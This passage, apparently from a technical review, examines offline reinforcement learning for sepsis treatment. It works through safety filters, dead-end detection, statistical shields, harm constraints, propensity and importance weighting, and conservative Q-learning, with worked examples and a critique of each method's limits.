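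That drop is nearly guaranteed, because the filter enforces the same rules used to count violations. The many violations that remained after training with a penalty are more informative. The drop doesn't show whether patients would benefit. The estimated survival rate of 78.4% is for the policy without the filter, and changing a fifth of its decisions could raise or lower that rate.

Filtering only at the moment of treatment can also fail because the Q-value of a permitted treatment may depend on a forbidden one later. In the earlier example, treatment A led to a state where a high dose seemed to save everyone, and treatment B to a state where a known therapy saves 75%. Suppose a rule forbids the high dose. The policy still chooses A, because A's Q-value was calculated as if the high dose would follow. The filter then blocks the high dose, the patient gets the medium dose, and the chance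 of survival is 72% instead of 75%. If the rule had also applied during learning, A's value would have been 0.99 × 0.72, or 0.71, and the policy would have chosen B, whose value is 0.74.

These rules take their definition of unsafe treatment from a guideline, which draws partly on knowledge from outside the records. A rule against excess fluid can therefore block a harmful treatment even if clinicians give it every day. But a rule treats all patients who meet its condition alike. Clinicians in Singapore broke the sulphonylurea rule in 1.9% of the visits where it applied. A strict filter would block all of those prescriptions, though only some were probably mistakes and others may have been sensible exceptions made for unrecorded reasons.

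### Rules that the policy can overrule

*Delphi*, a sepsis system by Tao, Qin and colleagues, applies rules by degree to avoid this problem. Each rule pairs a condition with a recommendation, such as "if blood pressure is low and lactate is high, give a medium vasopressor dose". The system then computes how well a patient fits the condition. A pressure of 55 mmHg counts as low to a degree of 0.9, and a lactate of 3.8 as high to a degree of 0.7. Multiplying these gives 0.63, which the rule's learned weight of 0.8 reduces to a support of about 0.50. A gate combines this support with the Q-values from a neural network to choose the treatment.

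A well-founded exception can get through such a gate, but so can a dangerous dose if its Q-value is high enough. The rules therefore guide the policy but do not guarantee that any treatment is blocked. Besides guideline rules, *Delphi* uses "behavioural" rules that Tao and colleagues extract from a deep Q-network trained on the same kind of records. If that network overrates a treatment, the error can return as a rule in the safety layer. The procedure discards rules that occur rarely, which removes some errors due to small samples but does not correct for confounding that makes a common treatment look good.

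Eight intensive-care physicians rated recommendations for 50 patients on a seven-point scale, without being told which came from *Delphi* and which from the original clinicians. *Delphi* scored 5.01 for safety and the clinicians 4.54. But the physicians were judging plausibility on paper, and *Delphi*'s recommendations came with written explanations from a language model, which may have raised its ratings. The most common reason physicians gave for rejecting a recommendation was that it left out key factors (30%).

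### Treatments that lead to dead ends

Another approach uses the deaths in the records to identify dead ends, which are states from which the patient will die whatever the clinicians do, though perhaps many hours later. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, and *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extended it.

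Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that treatment *a* leads to a dead end at the next step, and F_D(s, a) the probability that the patient dies at that step. The method requires that if the two add up to at least λ, the policy must choose the treatment with a probability of at most 1 – λ:

$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s,a) \le 1-\lambda$$

The records don't label dead ends, so nobody can count these probabilities directly. A Q-value can take their place. The method trains a network on a reward of –1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Its value Q_D(s, a) is then minus the probability that the patient eventually dies, assuming the best possible care after treatment *a*. Everyone who enters a dead end dies, so this probability is at least as large as P_D + F_D. The requirement therefore holds whenever

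$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment's Q_D is –0.9, for example, the policy may choose it at most one time in ten. In a true dead end, Q_D is –1 for every treatment, so the condition rules them all out.

In practice, the method trains a second network on a reward of +1 for survival, and marks a treatment as one to avoid when its values from both networks fall below chosen thresholds. It flags the whole state when the median values across all treatments fall below the thresholds.

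Killian and colleagues replaced the average outcome with the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 10%. It can never be higher than the overall average, so warnings come earlier. They also added the penalty from conservative Q-learning. On 1,237 held-out sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, the new method raised its first warning about 10 hours earlier on average. Its score for separating patients who died from those who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Adding only the penalty, or only modelling the full range of outcomes, raised the score to 0.77.

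Warnings also came earlier for patients who survived, by a similar number of hours. The new criterion can be very cautious. Each patient's outcome is –1 for death or 0 for survival. If 10% of patients in some state die, the worst 10% of outcomes are all deaths, and their average is –1, the same as for certain death. A network only approximates these values, but with accurate estimates and a 10% setting, the method would assign the same value to a patient with a 90% chance of survival as to one with no chance.

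The designer specifies only that death is the outcome to avoid and sets the thresholds, and the method learns the rest from the records. This makes it vulnerable to both kinds of confounding. Because of confounding by indication, it may flag a treatment as one to avoid for the patients who need it most. Withdrawal of care can also make the method's predictions self-fulfilling. If teams switch almost everyone who reaches a certain state to comfort care, the records will contain almost no survivors from that state, even if full treatment could have saved some. The method would then flag the state, and a clinician who trusted the flag would have a reason to withdraw care from the next patient too.

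Killian and colleagues make no causal claims for their method and warn against using it alone to exclude patients from treatment. It might be useful as an alarm that prompts a clinician to check on the patient, because a false alarm would then take up some of the clinician's time, whereas the same error in an automatic filter would cause a treatment to be withheld.

Tao and colleagues compared sepsis policies, including one that chose the treatments the original dead-end method rated least dangerous. On one estimate of performance, this policy scored about 0.7 when they sorted patients into 100 or 750 groups, and 3.0 when they used six groups. They interpreted the high score as support for putting safety first, but it is weak evidence about the treatments because the score changed so much when the same patients were regrouped.

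### Shields with a statistical guarantee

None of these filters offers a guarantee about how often a permitted treatment will lead to disaster. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) provides one by estimating the missing model from the records and assuming the worst case for every estimate.

They first estimate the probability of each transition from its frequency in the data, and put an interval around it. With *N* records of a treatment in a given state, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

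$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where δ_T is the accepted chance that this one interval misses the true probability. Dividing a total error chance δ among all the transitions ensures that every interval is right at the same time with a probability of at least 1 – δ.

The shield then computes the chance of reaching a target state, such as discharge, without first entering an unsafe one. It takes the least favourable probabilities *T* within the intervals:

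$$Q(s,a) = \min_{T} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

Here V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. The shield permits a treatment only if Q(s, a) is above 1 – θ, where θ is the highest acceptable risk.

The earlier table of three doses shows the effect if we set δ_T at 1%, use the observed survival rates as estimates, and require a worst-case survival of at least 60%.

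| Dose | Records | Survived | Margin η | Worst case | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 70% | 7 points | 63% | Yes |
| Medium | 396 | 72% | 8 points | 64% | Yes |
| High | 4 | 100% | 81 points | 19% | No |

The shield blocks the dose that misled plain Q-learning, and it would block an equally rare treatment that really did save everyone.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 – δ, every permitted action meets the safety threshold in the real system. The guarantee covers each action separately, assuming that the safest actions follow it, and does not count risks already taken. Suppose that the threshold, θ, is 20% and that each of 18 steps offers a harmless treatment and one that kills 19% of patients. The shield permits the dangerous treatment every time, because harmless treatment could follow. A policy that chose it at every step would kill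 98% of patients, even though the shield permitted each action. Optimising the policy for survival as well would discourage this, but the theorem does not rule it out.

The method also needs someone to specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible, because the records don't contain this knowledge. Death and discharge are easy to specify. Choosing unsafe states that precede death, such as very low blood pressure, takes the same clinical judgement as writing guideline rules, and the shield doesn't guard against any unsafe state left out. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. A dying patient may have none, in which case the shield allows the least bad action and others close to it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

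The experiments used four simulated tasks: randomly generated decision problems, a boat near a waterfall, a walk across a frozen lake with holes, and a small version of Pacman. Each experiment ran 1,000 times, with and without the shield. Shielded policies did better when data were scarce, but the difference mostly disappeared as data grew. In Pacman, the average of the ten worst shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On the frozen lake, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. That result is acceptable in a simulation but not for a patient in septic shock, who can't wait for more data.

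Clinical records are much further from these conditions than the number of states suggests. The simulated data came from policies that acted partly at random, so they covered many actions, and the recorded state contained everything relevant. The AI Clinician had about ten records for each of its 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. If each combination can lead to ten different states and δ is 10%, as in the experiments, the margin with ten records is 87 percentage points on either side, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 760 records for every combination, or 14 million decisions in total, about seventy times as many as in the training set. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods can give tighter intervals, but they would have to be much tighter to close this gap.

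Even with enough records, hidden confounding could make the shield block the wrong treatment. In the earlier example of confounding by indication, the recorded survival rates were 57% for aggressive treatment and 72% for mild treatment. If every patient had received the same treatment, the rates would have been 67.5% for aggressive treatment and 60% for mild. A shield that required 65% survival would therefore block aggressive treatment and permit mild treatment, when it should do the opposite. More data would narrow the intervals around the recorded rates without removing the bias.

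### Limits on harm to individual patients

A treatment that helps on average can still hurt some of the people who receive it. Chaoge, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints*, count a treatment as harmful to a patient if the outcome is worse than it would have been without the treatment. With Y¹ and Y⁰ for the two outcomes, the harm rate among patients with characteristics *x* is

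$$\mathrm{THR}(x) = P(Y^1 < Y^0 \mid X = x)$$

They then look for the policy with the highest expected reward whose overall harm rate stays below a chosen limit.

Dangerous treatments are hard to identify from past records because each patient reveals only one of two outcomes, the one with treatment or the one without it. Suppose that in a perfect randomized trial, 60% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive. The treatment may have saved 10% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 50% and killed 40% who would otherwise have lived. Both explanations fit the results exactly, and a larger trial would not distinguish between them.

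Earlier work avoided the problem by limiting the worst-case harm rate. Here that rate is 40%, so a limit of 5% would block the treatment for most patients, even if it harmed nobody and saved one in ten. Chaoge and colleagues object that such limits can make policies overly conservative. They instead assume that one hidden trait, such as physical resilience, moves a patient's outcome in the same direction with or without the treatment.

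Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general formula, which shows how much depends on that assumption. Let *r* and *r′* be the average outcomes under a treatment and a reference treatment, σ and σ′ their standard deviations, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The harm rate is

$$\mathrm{HR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r'-r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\rho\,\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

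The number ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes of the same patient, which no data can reveal. The shared trait that Chaoge and colleagues assume corresponds to ρ = 1. Suppose a treatment raises a health score by one point on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of one point with or without it. The same data then give these harm rates:

| Assumed ρ | Patients harmed |
|---|---|
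| 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0 | 24% |
| –1 | 31% |

A correlation ρ close to 1 is plausible when a treatment affects everyone's outcome in a similar way. That assumption fails when the treatment introduces a danger, such as an allergic reaction, that has little to do with how the patient would have done without the drug. Li and colleagues advise calculating results for a range of values of ρ instead of relying on a single value.

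The limits are also hard to enforce, even when the assumption is true. Chaoge and colleagues tested their method on two datasets with outcomes they had generated themselves, so they knew the true harm rate. The constraint reduced harm considerably, but the rate exceeded the limit in both datasets. With a limit of 3%, the true harm rate in one dataset was 5.0%, compared with 13.8% for a policy without a limit. With a limit of 2% in the other, it was 4.6%, compared with 9.2%. A hospital could not measure how far a policy exceeded its limit, because true harm is never observed.

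These tests involved a single decision. For sequences of decisions, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the estimated harm rate from the reward at each step, then apply a form of Q-learning. The penalty discourages risky treatments without forbidding any. They tested this on HIV treatment with 8,916 synthetic patients. Depending on the size of the penalty and ρ, the estimated harm rate fell from 27% to between 7% and 13%, while the outcome score fell from 6.06 to between 4.90 and 5.70.

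Applying this method to sepsis would require a different reward. The method compares the immediate outcomes of two treatments at the same step, but in the standard sepsis set-up every reward before the final step is zero, so no earlier treatment could count as harmful. A short-term measure such as blood pressure would provide a reward at each step, but extra fluid can improve blood pressure now and reduce survival later, so the penalty might favour the harmful treatment.

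Chaoge and colleagues also make a value judgment that can be disputed. They compare a treatment that benefits 70% of patients and harms 20% with one that benefits 40% and harms nobody, and consider the second clearly better when the stakes are high. The second treatment follows the principle of doing no harm. But suppose the benefits and harms are equally large and nobody can tell in advance whom the first treatment will hurt. Each patient's chance of benefit then exceeds their chance of harm by 50 percentage points with the first treatment and 40 with the second, so a patient could reasonably choose the first.

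The choice of reference treatment largely determines which treatments count as dangerous, even before any data are collected. Chaoge and colleagues define harm so that only patients who receive the treatment can be harmed, so a policy that withheld vasopressors from everyone in septic shock would have a harm rate of zero.

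## What does propensity weighting correct?

Confounding by indication can bias any method that learns from raw survival rates. If the records show how sick each patient was, propensity weighting can correct this bias. It weights each patient by the inverse of their propensity, which is the probability of the treatment they received, given their recorded state.

Take 1,000 patients, half of them mildly and half severely ill:

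| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Survived | Propensity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treated | 100 | 95 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Mild | Untreated | 400 | 360 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Severe | Treated | 400 | 240 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Severe | Untreated | 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 5 |

Treatment raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 40% to 60% in severe ones. But overall, 67% of treated patients survive (335 of 500), compared with 80% of untreated patients (400 of 500), because clinicians mostly treated the severe cases.

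Clinicians treated one mild patient in five, so each treated mild patient stands for five mild patients and gets a weight of 5. Each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1.25. The weighted number of survivors is 95 × 5 + 240 × 1.25 = 775 among the treated and 360 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 = 650 among the untreated, each out of a weighted total of 1,000. So the estimates are 77.5% survival if everyone were treated and 65% if nobody were.

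The general argument takes one line. With *S* for the recorded state, *A* for the treatment, *Y* for the outcome and p(a | s) for the propensity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Y}{p(a\mid S)}\right] = \sum_s P(s)\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]}{p(a\mid s)} = \sum_s P(s)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]$$

The propensity cancels, which leaves an average over all patients instead of only those whom clinicians chose to treat. That average is the effect of treating everyone only if consistency and positivity hold and there are no hidden confounders. For instance, the weights cannot correct for severity if nobody recorded it.

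Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because it relies heavily on a few patients. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of the 500 treated patients is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 400 × 1.25²) = 320, so they carry as much information as 320 patients with equal weights.

### Weights for a whole course of treatment

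To evaluate a policy π that makes several decisions, researchers multiply one ratio per step. The numerator is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment, and the denominator is its probability under the behaviour policy π_b:

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

This method is called importance sampling. In the example above, the numerator for the policy "treat everyone" is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, so the weights are 5, 1.25 and 0.

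The product becomes extreme over many steps. Suppose a policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, and clinicians match it with probability 0.5 at each of 18 steps. Then one trajectory in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, matches at every step. It gets a weight of 262,144, and the others get zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used data from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. If each patient had an 18-step record, there would be a 93% chance that none of them matched such a policy at every step.

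If one patient did match and survived, with a reward of 100, the simple weighted average would be 262,144 × 100 / 19,275, or about 1,360, although no policy can score above 100. Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights. With *G* for a patient's total reward:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The estimate lies between the lowest and highest observed rewards. It has some bias, which disappears as the amount of data grows. But if only one patient matches, the estimate equals that patient's reward.

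In the experiments of Gottesman and colleagues, the simple average produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Of 3,855 test patients in intensive care for sepsis, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and the effective sample size by the formula above can't be higher than that. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 had a non-zero weight. The 25 patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short record has fewer chances to deviate from the learned policy.

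In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) use two common methods to keep more patients. They soften the policy, so that it follows its own recommendation 90% of the time and the clinicians' pattern otherwise. In the 18-step example, a match then multiplies the weight by 1.9 and a mismatch by 0.1, so no patient's weight drops to zero. A large dataset would still need about 43,000 patients for each patient's worth of information, compared with 262,144 before. They also cap the product of these multipliers, at about 690 for 18 steps. The cap makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because the patients who best match the policy no longer count in full.

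Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and point out that shorter steps increase the variance because the same stay contributes more ratios to the product. A policy that decides every hour is therefore harder to evaluate than one that decides every four hours.

### Estimating the clinicians' probabilities

Nobody recorded the probability that a clinician would have chosen each treatment, so a model has to estimate it. The model must be well calibrated, not just able to predict the most likely treatment. Among the cases where it predicts a probability of 20%, clinicians should have given the treatment about 20% of the time.

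Small errors in the estimated probabilities compound over a sequence. If the true probability is 0.50 and the model predicts 0.56 at each of 18 steps, the final weight is 13% of what it should be. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels an error that is the same for everyone, but real errors differ from patient to patient. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) found that, in a simple simulation where an agent moves around a map for 15 steps, an average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the estimated value of a policy by more than 50%.

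Raghu and colleagues then compared models on sepsis records, measuring error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and 1 when they don't overlap. A neural network's error was 0.21 for the least ill patients and 0.43 for the most severely ill. A nearest-neighbour model, which counts what clinicians did for the most similar patients, had errors of 0.13 and 0.20. The comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour model, because the researchers also used nearest neighbours, in held-out data, to define the correct probabilities.

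Their other test doesn't have this problem. They split the patients into two groups and used one group's records to predict the other's average reward, which they could observe directly. When the groups differed in their use of vasopressors, the mean squared error was 2.04 with nearest neighbours and 4.65 with the neural network. The network's weights were least reliable for the most severely ill patients, for whom a wrong recommendation matters most.

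Estimated probabilities can work better than the true ones because they correct for chance variation in who was treated. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the behaviour policy from the same data used for the evaluation often reduced the error. In the severity example, suppose the true probability of treating a mild patient is 0.25 but, by chance, clinicians treated only 100 of the 500 mild patients. The true probability gives each treated patient a weight of 4, so together they stand for only 400 mild patients. The observed share of 0.2 gives each a weight of 5, so they stand for all 500.

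Another approach, marginalised weighting, avoids the long product by using a single ratio at each step. The ratio compares how often the new policy would reach a given state and treatment with how often the records contain them. In *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calibrating these weights reduced the average error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a set of benchmarks based largely on simulated robots. On CartPole, a simulated balancing task, the error fell from 0.176 to 0.110. These tests did not involve patients, and using a single ratio per step is only valid if the recorded state is Markov.

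### Do the weights make the groups comparable?

Spear and colleagues tested the sepsis data for covariate balance, which means that the weighted treatment groups are alike in every recorded variable. In the severity example, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients are severely ill before weighting, compared with 50% of both groups after weighting.

Spear and colleagues took two sequences of treatments, a′ and a″, up to step *t*, and compared the average of a recorded variable, such as blood pressure, between the patients who received each. With *n* patients in total, their metric is

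$$D = \frac{\left|\hat\mu_{a'}-\hat\mu_{a''}\right|}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\sigma^2_{a'}+\hat\sigma^2_{a''}\right)/n}}$$

The mean μ̂ for a sequence is an average over all *n* patients. Each patient who followed that sequence contributes their value of the variable divided by the product of their propensities, and every other patient contributes zero. The variance of these contributions is σ̂². They averaged D over pairs of sequences, took the median over the variables, and checked whether this median was below 0.25 and whether weighting had reduced it.

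The limit of 0.25 comes from studies that divide by a standard deviation. Spear and colleagues divide by a standard error, which is far smaller, and acknowledge that this makes D larger. Chance alone would give perfectly balanced groups an average D of about 0.8, so hardly any study could pass. Comparing the weighted records with the unweighted ones is more useful than applying this limit.

To estimate the propensities, they trained three versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and kept the one that best predicted the clinicians' choices in validation data. They used the macro F1 score, which averages performance over all treatments and is 1 for a perfect model. Test scores were 0.48 for the 25 combined treatments and 0.66 for the five fluid levels alone. Macro F1 depends only on which treatment the model picks, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities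 are calibrated. The chosen models also gave extra weight to rare treatments during training, which usually inflates the predicted probabilities of those treatments.

With all 25 treatments, weighting improved the balance of test patients for only the first two steps, or eight hours of a 72-hour record. With fluids alone it did so for four. Spear and colleagues also retrained the models on shortened records:

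| Maximum length of record | Steps with better balance, 25 treatments | Steps with better balance, fluids only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 2 | 5 |
| 8 steps | 3 | 4 |
| 13 steps | 2 | 4 |

Part of the reason is a lack of patients. With 25 treatments, there are 625 possible sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, so most groups soon contain very few people. Balance improved for three steps in the larger training set, but for only two when Spear and colleagues cut that set to the size of the test set. At later steps, some weights became so large that their variances were too large for the computer to store.

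The unstandardised difference between the groups kept growing at later steps, even though D seemed to recover. When one very large weight dominates, it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of D, so D approaches 1 however different the groups are.

Two standard remedies for extreme weights, clipping and self-normalising, made weighting appear to improve balance throughout the record, although it had little effect at later steps. Clipping sets a floor under the product of propensities. If the floor is 1/1,000 and each propensity is 0.5, every product is below the floor after ten steps, so every patient gets the same weight. A constant weight cancels out of D, leaving the same value as no weighting. Self-normalising, used in weighted importance sampling, divides each weight by the sum of the weights. It has a similar effect once a sequence has only one patient left, because that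 patient's weight is divided by itself and becomes 1. A hospital that saw only the clipped result might wrongly conclude that its data supported an 18-step comparison.

### Can a balance check find a hidden confounder?

Spear and colleagues describe the balance check as a test for hidden confounding as well as for a wrong propensity model. Their own derivation doesn't support this. For any recorded variable *X* among those used to compute the propensity,

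$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(A=1)\,X}{P(A=1\mid X)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[X]$$

and the same holds for the untreated. The proof needs only the correct probability of treatment given the recorded variables. It makes no assumption about anything else that influenced the clinician, so correct propensities balance the recorded variables whatever is missing from the records.

To argue for the stronger claim, they leave one variable out of the propensity model but keep it in the balance comparison. That would reveal an imbalance, but only in a recorded variable. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical quantity can verify that the data contain all confounders, so that claim has to rest on clinical knowledge.

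A failed check after the first step is also hard to interpret. In a trial where a coin flip determines whether each patient receives a vasopressor at each step, patients who received the drug at the first step have higher blood pressure by the second because the drug works. The propensities are known to be 0.5 and there is no confounding, yet D counts this difference as imbalance. The derivation for sequences omits this effect because it assumes that earlier treatments do not affect the states. A valid check would compare patients with the same earlier treatments but different current ones.

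The loss of balance after two steps could therefore mean that the propensity model is wrong, that there are too few patients, or that treatment changes blood pressure. It doesn't show that the sepsis studies are confounded. Spear and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that the available diagnostics can't establish that these studies are sound, still holds.

### How a policy can exploit the weights

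A weighted estimate is most reliable when someone chooses the policy before evaluating it. A program that searches for the policy with the highest estimate can raise that estimate by choosing a policy that gives little or no weight to patients with poor outcomes.

A different policy for the same 1,000 patients might treat mild cases as before but order a new drug for severe ones. Nobody in the records received that drug, so every severe patient has a weight of zero. Weighted importance sampling then uses only the treated mild patients. It estimates 95% survival, well above the 77.5% for treating everyone, although nothing is known about how the new drug would affect the severe half.

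Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, call this propensity overfitting. A policy can change which treatment a patient gets but not which patients arrive at the hospital, yet the weights let it appear to change both. Dividing by all 1,000 patients instead of the sum of the weights would lower the estimate to 47.5% and remove the advantage here. But if deaths count as –1 and survival as 0, a patient with no weight contributes 0, the best possible score, so dividing by all patients rewards the same overfitting.

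Testing the policy on separate patients may not expose the problem, because severely ill patients do badly in the validation set too, and the policy again avoids the treatments they received. Requiring each recommended treatment to have a minimum probability under the behaviour policy is more promising, but with dozens of continuous variables, almost every recorded state is unique. A model therefore has to estimate the probabilities from other patients, and it may assign a reasonable probability to a treatment that no similar patient received.

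Liu and colleagues' remedy is to allow only "eligible" actions, meaning treatments that clinicians gave to at least one patient whose state lies within a set distance of the current patient's. They tested it in a simulation of chemotherapy for brain tumours, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy found by trial and error. The method scored 96 on average, against 77 for two other weight-based methods, although their results varied a lot over the five runs. Those two methods also overestimated their own policies by about 16 points, while the new method's estimates were about right. When the simulated state was Markov, a cautious method based on Q-values scored 100, against 90 for the new method.

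On 2,995 test patients with sepsis, the new method had an estimated score of 92.3 and an effective sample size of 437. The best competing method scored 90.2 with an effective sample size of 298, and the clinicians scored 81.1. The confidence intervals of the two methods overlap, and the scores are calculated with the kind of weights that a policy can exploit. The larger effective sample size is better evidence that fewer patients had dropped out of the estimate. However, a single similar patient is weak support for a treatment, and that patient may have received it for a reason missing from the records.

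### What weights do during training

The weights discussed so far multiply patients' outcomes to estimate how well a policy would perform. Ren and Liao instead use weights to multiply the errors of the network that learns Q-values. Weighting the errors can have a much smaller effect than weighting the outcomes.

Suppose a program keeps a separate Q-value for every combination of state and treatment, and fits these values to targets *y* by minimizing the weighted squared error:

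$$L(Q) = \sum_i w(s_i,a_i)\,\bigl(Q(s_i,a_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

All *N* records of one combination have the same weight, because the weight depends only on the state and the treatment. Setting the derivative for that combination to zero gives

$$2\,w(s,a)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Q(s,a)-y_i\bigr)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

The weight cancels as long as it is positive. In the severity example, the value of treating a severe patient is 0.60 whether each record counts 1.25 times or 1,000 times. Q-learning repeats this fit with updated targets, so the weights make no difference in any round. They also aren't needed, because including severity in the state already makes the correction. The table has separate rows for mild and severe patients and shows that treatment is better for both.

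The weights change the result if the model is too simple to give each combination its own value. A model that ignores severity and has one value per treatment option learns 0.67 for treatment and 0.80 for no treatment without weights, but 0.775 and 0.65 with inverse-propensity weights. If the loss has no conservative penalty, the weights matter during training only through function approximation, where a model shares its parameters among many states. With a penalty, the weights no longer cancel, because they affect how far the penalty moves each value.

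A neural network shares parameters, but a large one may be flexible enough that the weights lose their influence. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one kind of error counting up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, networks with very different weights classified similar shares of new images as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on an image, about the same as the 78% among networks that differed only in their random starting values.

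The weights lose influence because they make some errors count more than others, and a network that classifies every training image correctly has no errors left. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of this effect. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the weights' influence, but how much depended on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to how clinicians assigned treatment.

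These experiments involved classification, where a network can often fit the training data perfectly. Q-values are averages of uncertain outcomes, so the finding may not apply to them directly. Ren and Liao also trained for at most 15 passes through the data, and Byrd and Lipton found that weights still matter early in training. Ren and Liao's weights may therefore have had some effect, but its size would depend on when training stopped.

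### A weight that depends on the unit of dose

Ren and Liao compute each weight from the inverse of the propensity, limited to the range from 0.1 to 10, and then divide by the average weight:

$$w = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{1}{\hat\beta(a\mid z)},\,0.1,\,10\right)$$

Here *z* is the encoder's summary of the patient's state. Because the doses are continuous, β̂ is a probability density, which they model with a normal distribution. Unlike a probability, a density has a unit. If the dose is in micrograms, the density is "per microgram", and its numerical value changes if the dose is expressed in a different unit.

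Suppose that for some state the model predicts a vasopressor dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Compare a patient who received exactly that dose with one who received 0.35:

| Unit of dose (per kg per minute) | Weight at the usual dose | Weight at the unusual dose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micrograms | 0.125 | 11.3, clipped to 10 | 1 to 80 |
| Nanograms | 125, clipped to 10 | 11,280, clipped to 10 | 1 to 1 |
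| Milligrams | 0.0001, clipped to 0.1 | 0.011, clipped to 0.1 | 1 to 1 |

The same two patients can receive equal weights or weights that differ by a factor of 80, depending on the scale used for doses, which has no medical meaning. Ren and Liao do not state which scale they used, so it is unclear how many records the limits affected. They acknowledge that they did not test other limits or the effect of a wrong propensity model.

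A ratio of two densities would avoid the problem, because the units cancel. The weights for evaluating a policy have this form, as do the stabilised weights common in causal inference, which divide the overall density of a dose by its density given the patient's state.

Ren and Liao intend their weight to reduce the influence of treatments that are frequent by convention, including the withdrawal of vasopressors in comfort care, but it may also do the opposite. Inverse propensity weighting reduces the influence of common treatments, and withdrawal is not always the common one. In the earlier example of very high lactate, only 30 of the 100 patients were in comfort care and received no vasopressor. A normal distribution fitted to all 100 doses gives each comfort-care record about 2.6 times the weight of each of the others, which raises the comfort-care share of the total weight from 30% to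 53%.

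## What does conservative Q-learning guarantee?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) targets an error that propensity weights don't correct, in which a treatment gets a high Q-value because the few patients who received it happened to do well. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for simulated robots and video games. CQL needs only about 20 extra lines of code and no separate model of how clinicians chose treatments, which partly explains its popularity in medicine. It also has theorems about when the learned values are too low rather than too high.

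### How the penalty works

Let β(a | s) be the probability of treatment *a* in state *s* under the behaviour policy, and let *y* be the ordinary Bellman backup. In each round, CQL chooses the Q-values that minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

- The first average takes the recorded states *D* but draws the treatments from μ, a distribution that the designer chooses. Minimizing it pushes the values of those treatments down.
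- The second average uses the treatments clinicians gave. Its minus sign pushes their values up.
- The squared error is the usual Q-learning objective, which keeps each value close to its backup.
- The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

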